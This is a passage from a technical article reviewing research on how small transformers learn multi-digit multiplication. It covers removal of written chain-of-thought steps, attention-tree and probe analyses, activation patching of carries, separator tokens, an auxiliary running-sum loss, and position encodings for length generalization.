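Gradual removal is fragile. Each time a token disappears, the loss changes abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics about past gradients. They also remove a few extra tokens in about 2% of cases, which gives the network some early practice at the next stage. On 7×7 problems, accuracy collapsed and never fully recovered if they left out either measure, or if they removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8. On 9×9 problems, one run succeeded and another that differed only in its random seed failed, so the 99% in the table describes a good run.

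Removing tokens from the end of the chain also worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the network can spread the work of the first steps over all the positions of the question, while the last steps depend on earlier ones and have only a few positions between them and the answer.

Training on written steps probably helps because it rewards partial progress, which standard training barely does for the middle digits. In the written product 8331 × 5, each digit needs only one new partial product and a carry of at most 8, so the network gets useful feedback on single products long before it can combine them.

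### The written steps for 8331 × 5015

Bai and colleagues used gradual removal on their much smaller network, without any pretraining. For 8331 × 5015 the steps are:

55614 + 013380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614

All numbers have the units digit first. In the usual order, the four products are 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, one for each digit of 5015. The numbers in parentheses are running totals, here 124,965 both times. The last total would be the answer, so the steps don't include it. (The example as printed in the paper lacks one digit in the first product and one in the last.)

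This chain has 46 tokens. At eight tokens per epoch, it shrinks like this:

| Tokens removed | Steps that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55614 + 013380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 8 | 3380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 16 | 421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 24 | 0000 (5694210) + 00055614 |
| 32 | 4210) + 00055614 |
| 40 | 055614 |
| 46 | none |

The chain-of-thought steps were gone after six epochs. Training converged after 13, and the network then got all 1,000 test problems right. Once the steps were gone, for about half of its training, it saw the same kind of examples as the network that failed, so the first six epochs must have moved its weights to a point from which ordinary training could learn multiplication.

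The attention patterns described below look more like a calculation by columns than like the steps the network used to write, which go row by row, multiplying all of 8331 by one digit at a time. The network may therefore not be carrying out those same steps internally, as the name "implicit chain of thought" suggests.

### Input digits and the running sum

To compare the two networks, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and checked which answer scores changed. They used 1,000 problems for every combination of input and answer position. For example, changing 8331 to 8431 in 8331 × 5015 changes the product from 41,779,965 to 42,281,465. The units and tens can't change, because a hundreds digit affects only the hundreds column and those above it.

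The successful network's scores followed this pattern, but the standard network's did not. A network that is always right has to respond whenever a new digit changes the answer, so the successful network's result was expected. The test is more useful for the failing standard network, where it shows which dependencies are missing.

Bai and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the running sum at each of columns 2 to 6. Each probe used the hidden state at that column's prediction slot, taken from the middle of the second layer, after attention and before the MLP. The successful network had the smaller average probe error.

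The written steps contain only whole products and totals, never the running sum, which is 49 in column 3 of 8331 × 5015. If the network computes the running sum, it didn't copy it from its training text.

But a probe can get fairly close to the running sum from the digits alone. For two random digits, ab is roughly 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, which can be computed without multiplying the digits together. Given all eight input digits but none of their products, a probe could predict the running sum of column 3 with an average error of about 13, compared with about 34 for always guessing the mean. An error well below 13 would therefore show that the hidden state contains products, and an error that stays below 0.5 would determine the output digit. Bai and colleagues compare the two networks with each other but not with this kind of baseline.

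The University of Chicago article says that the researchers could decode the running sum from one network but not the other. The paper reports only that the error was smaller for the first network than for the second.

### Tracing the hundreds digit

The attention patterns show how the network could bring the right digits together. From the first digit of the second number onward, each first-layer head attends to just two digits at each position, one from each number, and stores information about the pair in that position's hidden state. Second-layer heads then attend to a few of these positions and collect the stored information.

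Bai and colleagues call this an attention tree. The answer digit is the root, the positions that the second layer attends to are the branches, and the digit pairs from the first layer are the leaves. The same pair can serve several answer digits.

They trace it for the hundreds digit, c₂, which is the third digit the network writes. Its prediction slot is the position of the tens digit, c₁. Two second-layer heads matter here. One attends to the positions of b₀, b₂ and c₁, and the other to those of b₃, a separator and c₀. The first layer has stored these pairs there, among others:

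| Position | First-layer head | Digits it attends to | Their product in 8331 × 5015 | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 1 and 2 | a₂ and b₀ | 3·5 = 15 | 2 |
| b₂ | 1 | a₁ and b₁ | 3·1 = 3 | 2 |
| b₂ | 2 | a₀ and b₂ | 1·0 = 0 | 2 |
| c₀ | 1 | a₁ and b₀ | 3·5 = 15 | 1 |
| c₀ | 2 | a₀ and b₁ | 1·1 = 1 | 1 |

The first three rows are all the partial products of the hundreds column, and they add up to 18. The other two rows are the tens column's partial products, and they add up to 16, which gives a carry of 1. Adding this carry to 18 gives a running sum of 19, so the hundreds digit is 9.

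The product a₀b₀ is missing from the table, even though the hundreds digit can depend on it through two carries. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network might reuse information about a₀ and b₀ from other positions or get it through a weak attention link. They also note that the product matters little here.

The network may not need a₀b₀ to predict the hundreds digit, because it has already written the tens digit and attends to that position. In the example, the tens column adds up to 16 before the carry from the units, and its output digit is 6, so the carry must end in 0. That carry is never more than 8, so it must be 0.

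This shortcut always works for the hundreds digit, but not for higher digits. The carry into the hundreds column can be as large as 17, so the written hundreds digit can fit two possible carries that differ by ten. To choose between them, the network would need at least a rough estimate of the lower columns.

Bai and colleagues say that readers can find trees for all eight answer digits in the same way. The paper's attention maps are averages over 1,000 test problems. Attention weights show only where a head can get information, not which part of that information later layers use.

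The pairs in the table are grouped by column, while the training text grouped products by row. A network that repeated the training text's steps internally should contain the total 124,965 somewhere. Bai and colleagues don't probe for such totals, so the network could still compute them, but the attention tree doesn't require them.

An earlier result also suggests that networks can move away from the steps they learned from. In the 2023 experiments on school word problems, Deng and colleagues could at first translate the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps. After the emulator and student had trained together, the translations no longer made sense, although the answers were more accurate.

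### How two digits form a grid

A first-layer head that attends to two digits takes a weighted average of two vectors:

output = α · A(a) + (1 − α) · A(b)

Here A(a) is the digit's embedding after the head's linear map, and α is the share of attention on the first digit. Both digits go through the same map. (The formula leaves out position encodings. For a given pair of positions, they mostly shift all the outputs by the same amount.)

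If α stays the same, the 100 possible digit pairs give 100 outputs that form a Minkowski sum, the set of all points you get by adding a point from one set to a point from another. Suppose the ten digits lie on a circle of radius 1 and α is 0.8. The first digit then determines one of ten points on a circle of radius 0.8, and the second determines one of ten points on a circle of radius 0.2 centered on that point.

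Bai and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they plotted the head outputs in three dimensions. The outputs form one cluster for each value of one digit, and inside each cluster there are smaller clusters for the other digit, in the same arrangement as the large ones. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions in which the points vary most. For independent digits, the covariance of the outputs is

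Σ = α²Σ_A + (1 − α)²Σ_B

where Σ_A and Σ_B describe the spread of the two digits' vectors. Both come from the same embedding and the same linear map, so they have the same main directions. PCA therefore shows the large and the small pattern from the same angle. With α = 0.8, the large pattern has 16 times the variance of the small one.

If the two digits had equal weights, 3·5 and 5·3 would be at the same point, which is harmless because their products are equal. But on a single circle, equal weights would also merge pairs with different products. The digits 0 and 5 are opposite each other, and so are 1 and 6, so both pairs would have their midpoint at the center, even though their products are 0 and 6. The network can avoid this by using unequal weights or more dimensions than one circle has.

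The grid is much weaker evidence of multiplication than it looks. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, proves that a head's output is always a weighted average of its value vectors, and that adding the outputs of several heads gives points in a Minkowski sum. This follows from how attention works, whatever the task. Even a head with random weights would produce a grid if it always split its attention between two digits in the same way. Training had to find the steady attention to the right pair of digits, rather than the Minkowski sum itself, which the University of Chicago article describes as emerging naturally during training.

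*Into the Rabbit Hull* also proves that the shape of a Minkowski sum generally doesn't reveal which sets went into it. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. This is less of a problem for arithmetic, because Bai and colleagues know the digits in each problem and can see where the heads attend.

A more serious gap is that the grid doesn't contain the product, because a head with fixed attention weights can't multiply. The head's output identifies the pair of digits, so a nonlinear step can still compute the product from it. Bai and colleagues write that the first layer caches partial products, but its attention heads store only pairs of digits.

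The multiplication most likely happens in the first layer's MLP. At the position of b₂, the MLP receives both pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂). It could output the two products, or just their sum, since both belong to the hundreds column. The second-layer heads would then only need to add contributions from different positions, which averaging does well.

The running-sum probe could test this idea, because it reads the state before the second MLP. If the network multiplied only in that last MLP, the probe's error in column 3 couldn't get far below the digits-only baseline of 13. An accurate probe would mean the products already exist by then, either from the first MLP or from attention weights that change with the digits. The published analysis of MLP weights covers only the last layer, so it doesn't show what the first MLP does.

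### The pentagonal prism

Bai and colleagues plotted the network's last hidden state at the position where it predicts the hundreds digit, and found that the states for the ten digits lay at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The standard network's states showed no obvious pattern.

The prism combines two familiar Fourier features. The first principal component is parity, and the second and third are the circle of period 5:

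| Angle on the circle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even end | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Odd end | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

Digits that differ by 5 are directly opposite each other on the two ends. Around either end, neighboring digits differ by 4 or 6.

To measure how well waves describe the network, Bai and colleagues fitted six functions: a constant, parity, and a cosine and sine at periods 10 and 5. They took this choice from work on large pretrained language models. Each fit describes ten values, one for each digit, and R² is the share of their variance that the fit explains:

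| What they fitted | Median R², six functions | Median R², all ten functions |
|---|---|---|
| Digit embeddings | 0.84 | 1 |
| Output weights of the last MLP | 0.95 | 1 |
| Last hidden state | 0.99 | 1 |

The last column contains no information about the network, because the full set of waves fits any ten values perfectly. (The paper describes the full set as eight-dimensional, but it has ten terms.)

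The six-function fits should also be compared with fits to random values. Ten values have nine degrees of freedom after their mean is subtracted, and five of the six functions can explain variance around that mean, so the expected R² for random values is 5/9, or about 0.56. The embeddings' R² of 0.84 is higher, but less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero.

The other two fits are harder to interpret. A hidden state doesn't come with one value per digit, so Bai and colleagues took its dot product with each of the ten digit embeddings. They did the same with the MLP's output weights. The embeddings already consist largely of these waves, so even random hidden states would probably score above 0.56 after this step. Fitting random states, or those of the standard network, in the same way would test this, but the paper gives fits only for the successful network.

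Still, perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a fit of 0.99 for the last hidden state. A network could answer perfectly by giving the right digit one high value and all nine wrong digits the same low value, and the six functions would also explain only 5/9 of the variance in that case. The much better fit means that the values of the wrong digits vary regularly with their distance from the right digit on these waves.

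Like the period-10 circle, the prism doesn't encode the carry, so the model has to get it from somewhere else, such as the stored pairs and the digits already written.

### Replacing a stored value

None of these experiments replaces a hidden state inside the network, so they can't show that the network uses the attention tree or the running sum. A simple patching test would be to run the model on 8431 × 5015, save the first layer's output at the position of b₀, and insert it at the same position in a run on 8331 × 5015.

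At that position, the network has processed only one digit of the second number, so the patch can change only products with b₀. If the tree is right, a₂b₀ becomes 20 instead of 15. The running sum then rises from 19 to 24, so the hundreds digit should change from 9 to 4. The carry rises to 2, so the thousands digit should become 0. In the real product 8431 × 5015, the thousands digit is 1 because a₂b₁ also changes. An answer with 0 in the thousands place would be good evidence that the network stores single pairs and adds them up by column. If the network keeps copies of the pair at other positions, the effect could be weaker.

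Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) ran a similar test on a different 4×4 network in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. The network has six layers and writes the highest digit first. They trained it without written steps but with a space between digits, which the next section discusses. The network predicts each answer digit at the space before it.

They took pairs of problems with different carries into the same column. In at least 90% of pairs, the column sum was identical in both problems. For example, if the sum in column 3 is 48, the output digit is 8 with a carry of 10 and 3 with a carry of 5. They then replaced the hidden state at the first problem's prediction slot with the one from the second problem. The output digit changed to the one implied by the second problem's carry in 46% of cases when they replaced the state after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84%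 after the fifth. Replacing the state at any other position after those layers had almost no effect.

Satariyan and colleagues also tried other differences between the two carries. For column 3, the digit shifted from the network's original answer by the right amount 95% to 100% of the time. For columns 4 to 6, it often didn't. In column 4, the effect first appeared at the slot of the next higher digit. This network writes that digit earlier, and that digit also depends on the carry into column 4.

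In this network, the digit embeddings lie on a circle in their usual order, so 3 is next to 2 and 4, whereas on the two-layer network's prism, 3 is next to 7 and 9 and opposite 8. The remaining errors are almost always off by one. This could be because the network sometimes lands slightly too far along the circle, but an off-by-one carry would have the same effect.

Before the last layer, the states at the prediction slot of column 3 also form a ring, in order of the carry from 0 to 30. In the last layer, they group by output digit. A linear probe can't read values around a closed ring, because the highest and lowest values are next to each other. The two networks may therefore store what they need for carrying in different forms, or each may have a second representation that nobody has looked for.

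Satariyan and colleagues point out that their patching doesn't show whether the slot stores the carry or the running sum. If both problems have a column sum of 48, transferring a carry of 5 has the same effect as transferring a running sum of 53. Pairs of problems with different column sums would distinguish the two possibilities. If the second problem had a column sum of 41 and a carry of 5, transferring its carry to the first problem would give 48 + 5 = 53 and the digit 3, while transferring its running sum of 46 would give the digit 6.

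## Two interventions that make single-pass multiplication learnable

Satariyan and colleagues trained their network on questions and answers alone, with no written steps at any stage. Bai and colleagues had earlier avoided written steps in another way, by keeping the format of their problems and adding a second loss that trains the network to predict the running sum. In both cases the network starts writing the answer immediately, with one pass through its layers for each token.

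### A loss on the running sum

Bai and colleagues took two attention heads in the second layer and gave each a vector of weights, wₕ. It turns the head's output at a prediction slot into a single number:

zₖʰ = wₕ · (output of head h at the prediction slot of column k)

The auxiliary loss is the average squared difference between these numbers and the true running sums, over both heads and all eight columns:

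L_aux = ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ (zₖʰ − ĉₖ)²

The network then trains on L = L_answer + λ·L_aux, where L_answer is the standard next-token loss and λ sets the weight of the auxiliary loss. For 8331 × 5015, the targets from the units column up are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The numbers zₖʰ aren't used to compute the answer, so the network doesn't need wₕ after training.

With this addition, the two-layer network that had stalled at about 1% reached 99% on 4×4 problems.

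The extra loss probably helps because it rewards partial progress. Standard training barely does this for the middle digits, but the squared error on the running sum falls steadily as the network uses more of the input. With random factors, using a single input digit removes 9% to 11% of the error compared with always guessing the average. Using all eight digits, without multiplying any of them together, removes about 85%.

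A head can add up digits by attending to them, so the loss may first train the heads to attend to the right digits. The remaining 15% requires the products themselves, and the estimate must be very accurate because an error of 1 gives a wrong digit. The loss applies to the heads' outputs before the second MLP, so the products must come from the first layer's MLP or from attention weights that depend on the digits.

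The network still learns the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then columns 2, 3, 4 and 6, and finally column 5. Column 5 comes last even though columns 3 and 4 have more partial products, and Bai and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that a squared error gives more weight to columns whose sums vary widely, and the sums in columns 3 and 4 vary more than those in column 5. The sums in column 6 vary even less, but that column has only one partial product.

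The attention patterns partly match those of the network that learned from a removed chain of thought. The first layer again attends to pairs of digits, which gives an attention tree. But one second-layer head also attends at once to all the digits that an answer digit depends on, which for the hundreds digit are a₀, a₁, a₂, b₀, b₁ and b₂. This head could supply the estimate that needs no multiplication, especially if it is one of the two heads with the auxiliary loss. Those two heads also differ from the heads in the earlier network, which divided the digit pairs for the hundreds digit between them, because each has to predict the whole running sum by itself. Bai and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms are similar but not necessarily the same.

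The auxiliary loss replaces the chain of thought with training on a different intermediate result, the running sum. Once the network has that sum, it only needs to find the last digit. The experiment therefore doesn't show which part of the calculation was holding standard training back. Training the heads on column sums without carries would help identify it. If that worked equally well, the main obstacle would be collecting the products, and if it failed, carries would matter more.

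### Spaces between the digits

Satariyan and colleagues changed the text instead of the loss. In their spaced format, 8331 × 5015 becomes

8 3 3 1 * 5 0 1 5 = 4 1 7 7 9 9 6 5

and every space is a token of its own, so the line has 35 tokens instead of 18. Shorter numbers get leading zeros. The compact format is the same without the spaces. Their network is a small version of the Llama architecture, with six layers, four attention heads and 4.8 million parameters outside the embeddings. It trained on a million problems with factors from 0 to 9999.

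The best spaced run got 89% of the test problems right, and two runs with other random seeds got 80% and 78%. The compact format got 1%, although its training curves cover 200,000 steps and those of the spaced runs cover 100,000. When the network wrote out its working, it reached 100% after 13,000 steps.

Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help by giving the network positions where it can predict a digit without also having to represent one. In the compact format, the network predicts the thousands digit of 8331 × 5015 = 41779965 from the position of the digit before it, the second 7. The hidden state there has to represent that 7 for use at later positions and also work out the next digit. In the spaced format, the network predicts the thousands digit from the space after the 7 instead. After training, the embedding of the space lies near the center of the circle formed by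 the embeddings of the ten digits.

Satariyan and colleagues also choose training problems by how many columns receive a nonzero carry, so that every count from 0 to 7 is well represented. Problems with many carries are common under uniform sampling, but the researchers believe they are rare and balance the counts for that reason. With uniformly random factors, the tens column receives a carry 58% of the time, the highest column 67%, and each of the five columns between them at least 86%. The average problem has about six carries.

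Balancing the counts therefore gives the network many more easy problems, such as 1021 × 1022, where every column sum is below 10 and so is itself the output digit. Extra easy problems also helped Qiu and colleagues' networks, which did badly even at multiplying by a single digit when trained only on full 5×5 products. The easy problems may also have helped the spaced network, but they can't explain the gap between the formats if both used the same data.

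The compact result is surprisingly bad for such data. If the 2,000 test problems had the same balance as the training problems, roughly 250 of them needed no carrying, yet the network got only about 20 of the 2,000 right. It would then have failed on nearly all the easiest problems, which suggests something more basic than trouble with carries. Satariyan and colleagues ran the compact format only once, so the run may have gone badly by chance.

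In the spaced format, the network learned the highest and lowest digits first, then columns 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and finally 3 and 4. Satariyan and colleagues call this "carry-chain order", but carries only go upward from the units, while the network learned from both ends. A network with 50% exact-match accuracy has therefore usually learned the outer digits but still makes mistakes on a few in the middle.

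### A ring of carries

The hidden states form a separate ring-shaped cloud at every prediction slot, including the thousands digit, where a state's angle corresponds to the carry.

The states for problems without carries occupy short arcs of the ring, while those for problems with carries in all seven columns form nearly closed rings. The code is the same in both cases, but problems with many carries include more distinct carry values, so they cover more of the ring. The lowest columns form only arcs because few carry values are possible there.

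An arc alone would be weak evidence of a circular code, because these plotting methods often bend an ordered line of points into a curve. The nearly closed rings are harder to explain this way.

The ring also contains more information than is needed to compute the thousands digit. Carries of 3 and 13 lead to the same output digit, so the last digit of the carry would be enough, but the ring still distinguishes the two. The states group by output digit only in the last layer, so the network seems to compute the size of the carry first and reduce it to a digit at the end.

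### Moving a carry from one problem to another

To test whether the network uses these states, Satariyan and colleagues transferred them between problems with different carries. For example, 8909 × 0606 and 8909 × 0006 both have a column sum of 48 in the thousands column. The carry into that column is 10 in the first problem and 5 in the second, so the thousands digits are 8 and 3. A test with this pair would go as follows:

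1. Run 8909 × 0006 and save the hidden state at the space before the thousands digit, after a chosen layer.
2. Run 8909 × 0606 up to the same layer, and replace the hidden state at the same space with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run. If the saved state supplies the carry, the thousands digit changes from 8 to 3.

The layers, or blocks, are numbered 0 to 5. When the carry in the thousands column was changed from 10 to 5, the success rate at that column's own slot rose from 46% after block 2 to 67% after block 3 and 84% after block 4. After blocks 0 and 1, the effects were at most 11% and spread over several input and answer positions. The increase suggests that the slot still receives information in the middle layers, which can overwrite part of the transplanted state. Replacing the state after block 5 always transfers the other problem's answer because no later layer can bring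 in information from other positions, so Satariyan and colleagues use it only as a check.

Matching the column sums is essential. When they instead inserted the average state of many problems with the desired carry, the digit came out as predicted only about 10% of the time, no better than chance. With matched pairs, the same test succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. (These figures are for column 4, with the state replaced after every layer.)

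With matched column sums, moving a running sum changes the digit in the same way as moving a carry, so the test can't distinguish them. The ring is evidence for the carry, because column sums vary so much that states ordered by running sum wouldn't also be ordered by carry. But the test replaces the whole hidden state. Moving a state only along the ring would show whether the later layers use the angle.

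By block 1, the transfer always worked in column 7, where the digit is the carry itself because there are no partial products. By the same block, it worked 78% of the time in column 1, which receives its carry from a single product. In columns 2 to 6, the transfer had an effect only in later blocks.

Column 4 gets its carry indirectly, through the slot of column 5, which comes earlier in the text. Replacing the state at column 5's slot worked 36% to 39% of the time after blocks 2 and 3, while replacing the state at column 4's own slot had no effect up to block 3.

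After block 4, replacing the state in column 4's own slot still transferred the carry only 15% of the time. The last layer must therefore get much of the information from elsewhere, perhaps from both slots at once. Replacing the two states together would test this. Satariyan and colleagues report a similar indirect route for column 5 but haven't identified the attention heads that pass the carries on.

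#### Errors of plus or minus one

The remaining off-by-one mistakes are mostly in columns 3 and 4, and they could come from the carry or from the digit circle. The columns below the affected one could show which source is more likely. In 8909 × 0606, the three lowest columns add up to 10,854, so the carry into the thousands column is 10, with 854 left over. A network that estimates this carry should make most of its mistakes when the leftover is close to 0 or 999, because a small error then pushes the estimate past a whole number. Mistakes from small errors on the digit circle should depend little on the leftover.

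### How far the two results are comparable

Both interventions raise the accuracy from about 1%, but nearly everything else about the experiments differs:

| | Auxiliary loss | Separators |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Bai and colleagues | Satariyan and colleagues |
| Layers | 2 | 6 |
| Training problems | 80,800 | 1 million, with balanced carry counts |
| Digit order | units first | highest first |
| Format | digits side by side | a space between digits |
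| Supervision | answers and running sums | answers only |
| Exact-match accuracy | 99% | 89%, 80% and 78% |
| Accuracy without the intervention | about 1% | 1% (one run) |
| Digits learned last | column 5 | columns 3 and 4 |

(The table assumes that the auxiliary loss run used the same problems as Bai and colleagues' other runs.)

The digit order should make the task harder for Satariyan and colleagues' network, because the network can't use the lower digits of the answer to narrow down a carry. But it has three times as many layers and about twelve times as many problems.

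More data alone probably doesn't explain its success. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks from random weights on 808,000 multiplication problems, varying the share that came with written steps from none to all. When that share was small, the accuracy of the networks' most likely answers stayed close to 0%.

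### Does the local-optimum explanation survive?

Satariyan and colleagues' spaced network learned multiplication from answers alone, using gradient descent with ordinary next-token prediction. This is a counterexample to the broad conclusion Bai and colleagues draw from their failed runs, that such training doesn't encourage transformers to learn the long-range dependencies multiplication requires.

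In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had already trained a randomly initialized GPT-2 Small on 300,000 multiplication problems with factors of one to five digits. When they padded all numbers with zeros to the same length and wrote the highest digit first, the model reached 73% accuracy on problems with two four-digit factors. When they kept the padding but wrote the units digit of the answer first, it reached 100%, both on these problems and on those with two five-digit factors. If all combinations of lengths were equally common, only about 12,000 of the training problems had two four-digit factors, far fewer than Bai and colleagues used.

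Shen and colleagues also wrote a space before each digit, but only to make the tokenizer treat every digit as a separate token. GPT-2's tokenizer normally joins a space to the character after it, so these spaces probably added no extra positions. Qiu and colleagues also report 99.9% on 5×5 products without separators, although their 2026 paper gives the same accuracies as their 2024 paper while describing 5,000 training iterations instead of 2,000. Free prediction slots may help, but don't seem necessary. Padded short numbers, Qiu and colleagues' easy examples, and balanced carry counts also all let a network train on problems with few nonzero products or carries.

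Apart from providing free slots, separators could help by marking the columns more clearly and by giving the network more positions in which to calculate. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) offers some support for the second idea. On one task, meaningless dots between the question and the answer raised a pretrained DeepSeek model's accuracy from 61% to 70%, while filler before the question didn't help. To separate the effect of extra positions from that of free slots, one could put all the extra spaces just before the answer and write its digits side by side. If accuracy stayed high, the extra positions would matter more than the free slots.

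The spaced format roughly doubles the distance between any two digits, yet the network learns far better with it, so "long-range dependency" can't mainly be a problem of distance in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that the dependency comes from writing numbers as a sequence and processing them with a transformer. On a grid of partial products, each step of multiplication involves only neighboring cells. But using a grid changes the problem, so it does little to explain why training fails on ordinary digit sequences. As Bai and colleagues point out, a middle digit depends on many products, and this is still true in both of their formats and in Satariyan and colleagues' spaced one.

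The separator result shows that answer-only training can find a solution, so the local-optimum explanation can't apply to transformers in general. It may still be right for Bai and colleagues' networks, which had no separators or extra easy problems. The failed compact run fits this narrower claim, but it was a single run, and another seed might succeed.

Neither intervention shows that the failing network is in a local optimum rather than on a long plateau. A network can still learn a task after its training curve has long been flat, as Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments on parity show. Parity is the task of telling whether a list of bits has an even or odd number of a given symbol. Knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help, much as knowing only some of the products barely helps with a middle digit. Next-token training eventually solved the task for 11 and 12 bits, but about ten million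 training sequences weren't enough for 50 bits.

Training Bai and colleagues' two-layer network on the same 80,800 problems with spaces added would be a more direct test of their explanation. If the network succeeded with spaces over several seeds but kept failing without them, the format would be the cause. If it failed with both formats, the extra layers or the different training problems would have to explain at least part of Satariyan and colleagues' success.

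## Position encodings and multiplication of longer numbers

Transformers that have learned to multiply numbers of one length usually fail on longer ones. Length generalization works much better for addition, and much of the difference comes from how transformers track each digit's place.

### Fixed offsets and growing sets of pairs

In a sum, column k depends only on the digits aₖ and bₖ and a carry. If padding gives all numbers the same width, each of these digits is the same distance from the answer digit in the text for every column. In a product, column k depends on every pair aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. The fullest column has four such pairs when both numbers have 4 digits, and ten when both have 10. Problems with longer numbers than those in training therefore include columns with more pairs than any column in the training problems.

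The task is easier if the second number, the multiplier, has a fixed length. With a two-digit multiplier, the column sum is

sₖ = aₖb₀ + aₖ₋₁b₁

Each column uses only two digits of the first number, however long that number is: the digit in the same place and the one just below. Every column also uses the same two multiplier digits, b₀ and b₁, so their distance from the answer digit changes from column to column. A good encoding would therefore locate the first number's digits relative to the answer digit, and the multiplier's digits by their place in the multiplier.

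A fixed multiplier also limits the carries, which never exceed 9m − 1 for a multiplier with m digits. When both numbers get longer, the carries can become larger than any in training.

Short training problems don't determine what a network should do with longer ones. Xu and colleagues argue that a transformer with a separate encoding for each position, trained on sums of n-digit numbers, computes (a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ). This function is right for every training problem but ignores all but the last n digits of each number. A similar function would fit short products just as well. How the network handles extra digits depends on its architecture, including its position encoding.

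### Absolute, relative and no position encoding

An absolute encoding has one vector for each position in the text, and the network adds that vector to the embedding of the token at that position. If the training numbers have at most five digits, none of them has a digit in the sixth place, so the network cannot learn how to process one.

A relative encoding uses distances instead. An attention head's weight on position j, seen from position i, comes from a score qᵢ · kⱼ, where qᵢ and kⱼ are linear functions of the two hidden states. One common relative encoding changes the score to

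qᵢ · (kⱼ + pᵢ₋ⱼ)

where the vector p depends only on the distance between the two positions. What the network learns about adding one column can then apply to all of them.

Some transformers have no position encoding. If each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, a network with several layers can still work out the order of the tokens, but one layer isn't enough. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove in *Position Coupling* that if two questions contain the same tokens in a different order and end in the same token, a one-layer network without position encoding gives the same first answer token for both. For example, it would give the same first digit for 12 × 34 and 21 × 34, although the correct answers are 408 and 714.

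Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, compared absolute and relative encodings in networks that read the whole problem and predict all answer digits in parallel. After training on sums of numbers with up to five digits, the best network with a relative encoding got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right. No network with an absolute encoding got more than 3.1% right at six digits. For products, the first number again had up to five digits in training:

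| Digits in multiplier | Encoding | 5-digit first number | 6 digits | 7 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absolute | 100% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 1 | relative | 100% | 12.2% | 0% |
| 2 | absolute | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | relative | 100% | 16.9% | 0% |
| 3 | absolute | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | relative | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |

The relative encoding fails even with a one-digit multiplier, where each column sum is the single product aₖb₀. This is probably because the distance to b₀ changes from column to column, so longer products involve distances that the network never had to use in training.

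Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to a missing symmetry. Shifting both numbers by one place shifts their sum by one place but their product by two. This explanation is incomplete, because shifting just the first number shifts the product by one place. A relative encoding suits the first number but not the multiplier.

Networks can handle longer numbers than they were trained on when the extra digits don't affect the answer. Jelassi and colleagues also trained networks to give only the remainder of a product of multi-digit numbers. For remainders modulo 100, which depend only on the last two digits of each factor, one network with a relative position encoding got every problem right with 35-digit numbers. For remainders modulo 101, which depend on every digit, the networks learned the task at the training lengths but failed on longer numbers.

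### Adding long numbers to the training data

Jelassi and colleagues then trained networks on some longer products. They first took a network that had learned to multiply 5-digit numbers by 3-digit numbers and trained it further on 35-digit by 3-digit problems. With 1,000 examples it learned the new length, but it could no longer solve the 5-digit by 3-digit problems.

Mixing a few long examples into the original training set worked much better. They call this priming. With 50 long examples among 5,000, a network reached close to 100% on both 5×3 and 35×3 problems. With fewer than 25, it didn't learn the longer ones. Larger training sets needed more priming, but not in proportion:

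| Training examples | Long examples needed for 90% accuracy at 35×3 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 100 |

The network probably saw far more than 50 long products, because Jelassi and colleagues fix only the first numbers in advance and draw a new multiplier each time. The network learned 35×3 multiplication after about 1,500 passes, so each of the 50 long numbers would have appeared with most of the possible multipliers. That makes nearly 40,000 different long products from only 50 different 35-digit numbers.

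Priming isn't length generalization in the strict sense, because the training set contains the longer length. It also doesn't produce a rule for other lengths. After priming with 35-digit numbers, the network learned only that length in addition to the original ones. When Jelassi and colleagues primed it with only even lengths, it failed on the odd lengths in between. When they used 500 examples that included every length from 6 to 35, accuracy was above 95% at all of them. A network with a general rule for columns wouldn't need examples of 21-digit numbers if it already had examples of 20-digit and 22-digit numbers.

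### Encodings built for arithmetic

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) treats the two factors differently. Its uniform position encoding gives each digit of the multiplier its own vector (c₁, c₂ and c₃ for a three-digit multiplier), which stays the same whichever other position it is paired with. All other pairs of positions use a relative encoding. This matches the formula for the column sum, where the multiplier's digits stay the same and the first number's digits shift with the column.

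Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a network on three-digit multipliers and first numbers of up to five digits. At 16 digits, it kept 90% of its original accuracy. With only a relative encoding, the network failed on longer numbers, as in the experiments of Jelassi and colleagues. Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried to teach the symmetry through the data, by adding zeros to the end of the first number and the answer. This improved the results with the relative encoding, but they were still worse than with the uniform one.

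Accuracy dropped at 20 digits, which Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute to the format. They padded every first number to a width of 20, so the training examples always had some padding between the multiplication sign and the first digit. A 20-digit number leaves no room for padding. In the abstract, they claim generalization to 50 digits for both addition and multiplication, but they tested multiplication only up to 20. They also used a small set of longer problems to choose the best version of each network, so the longer lengths weren't entirely unseen.

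#### The same number for the same place

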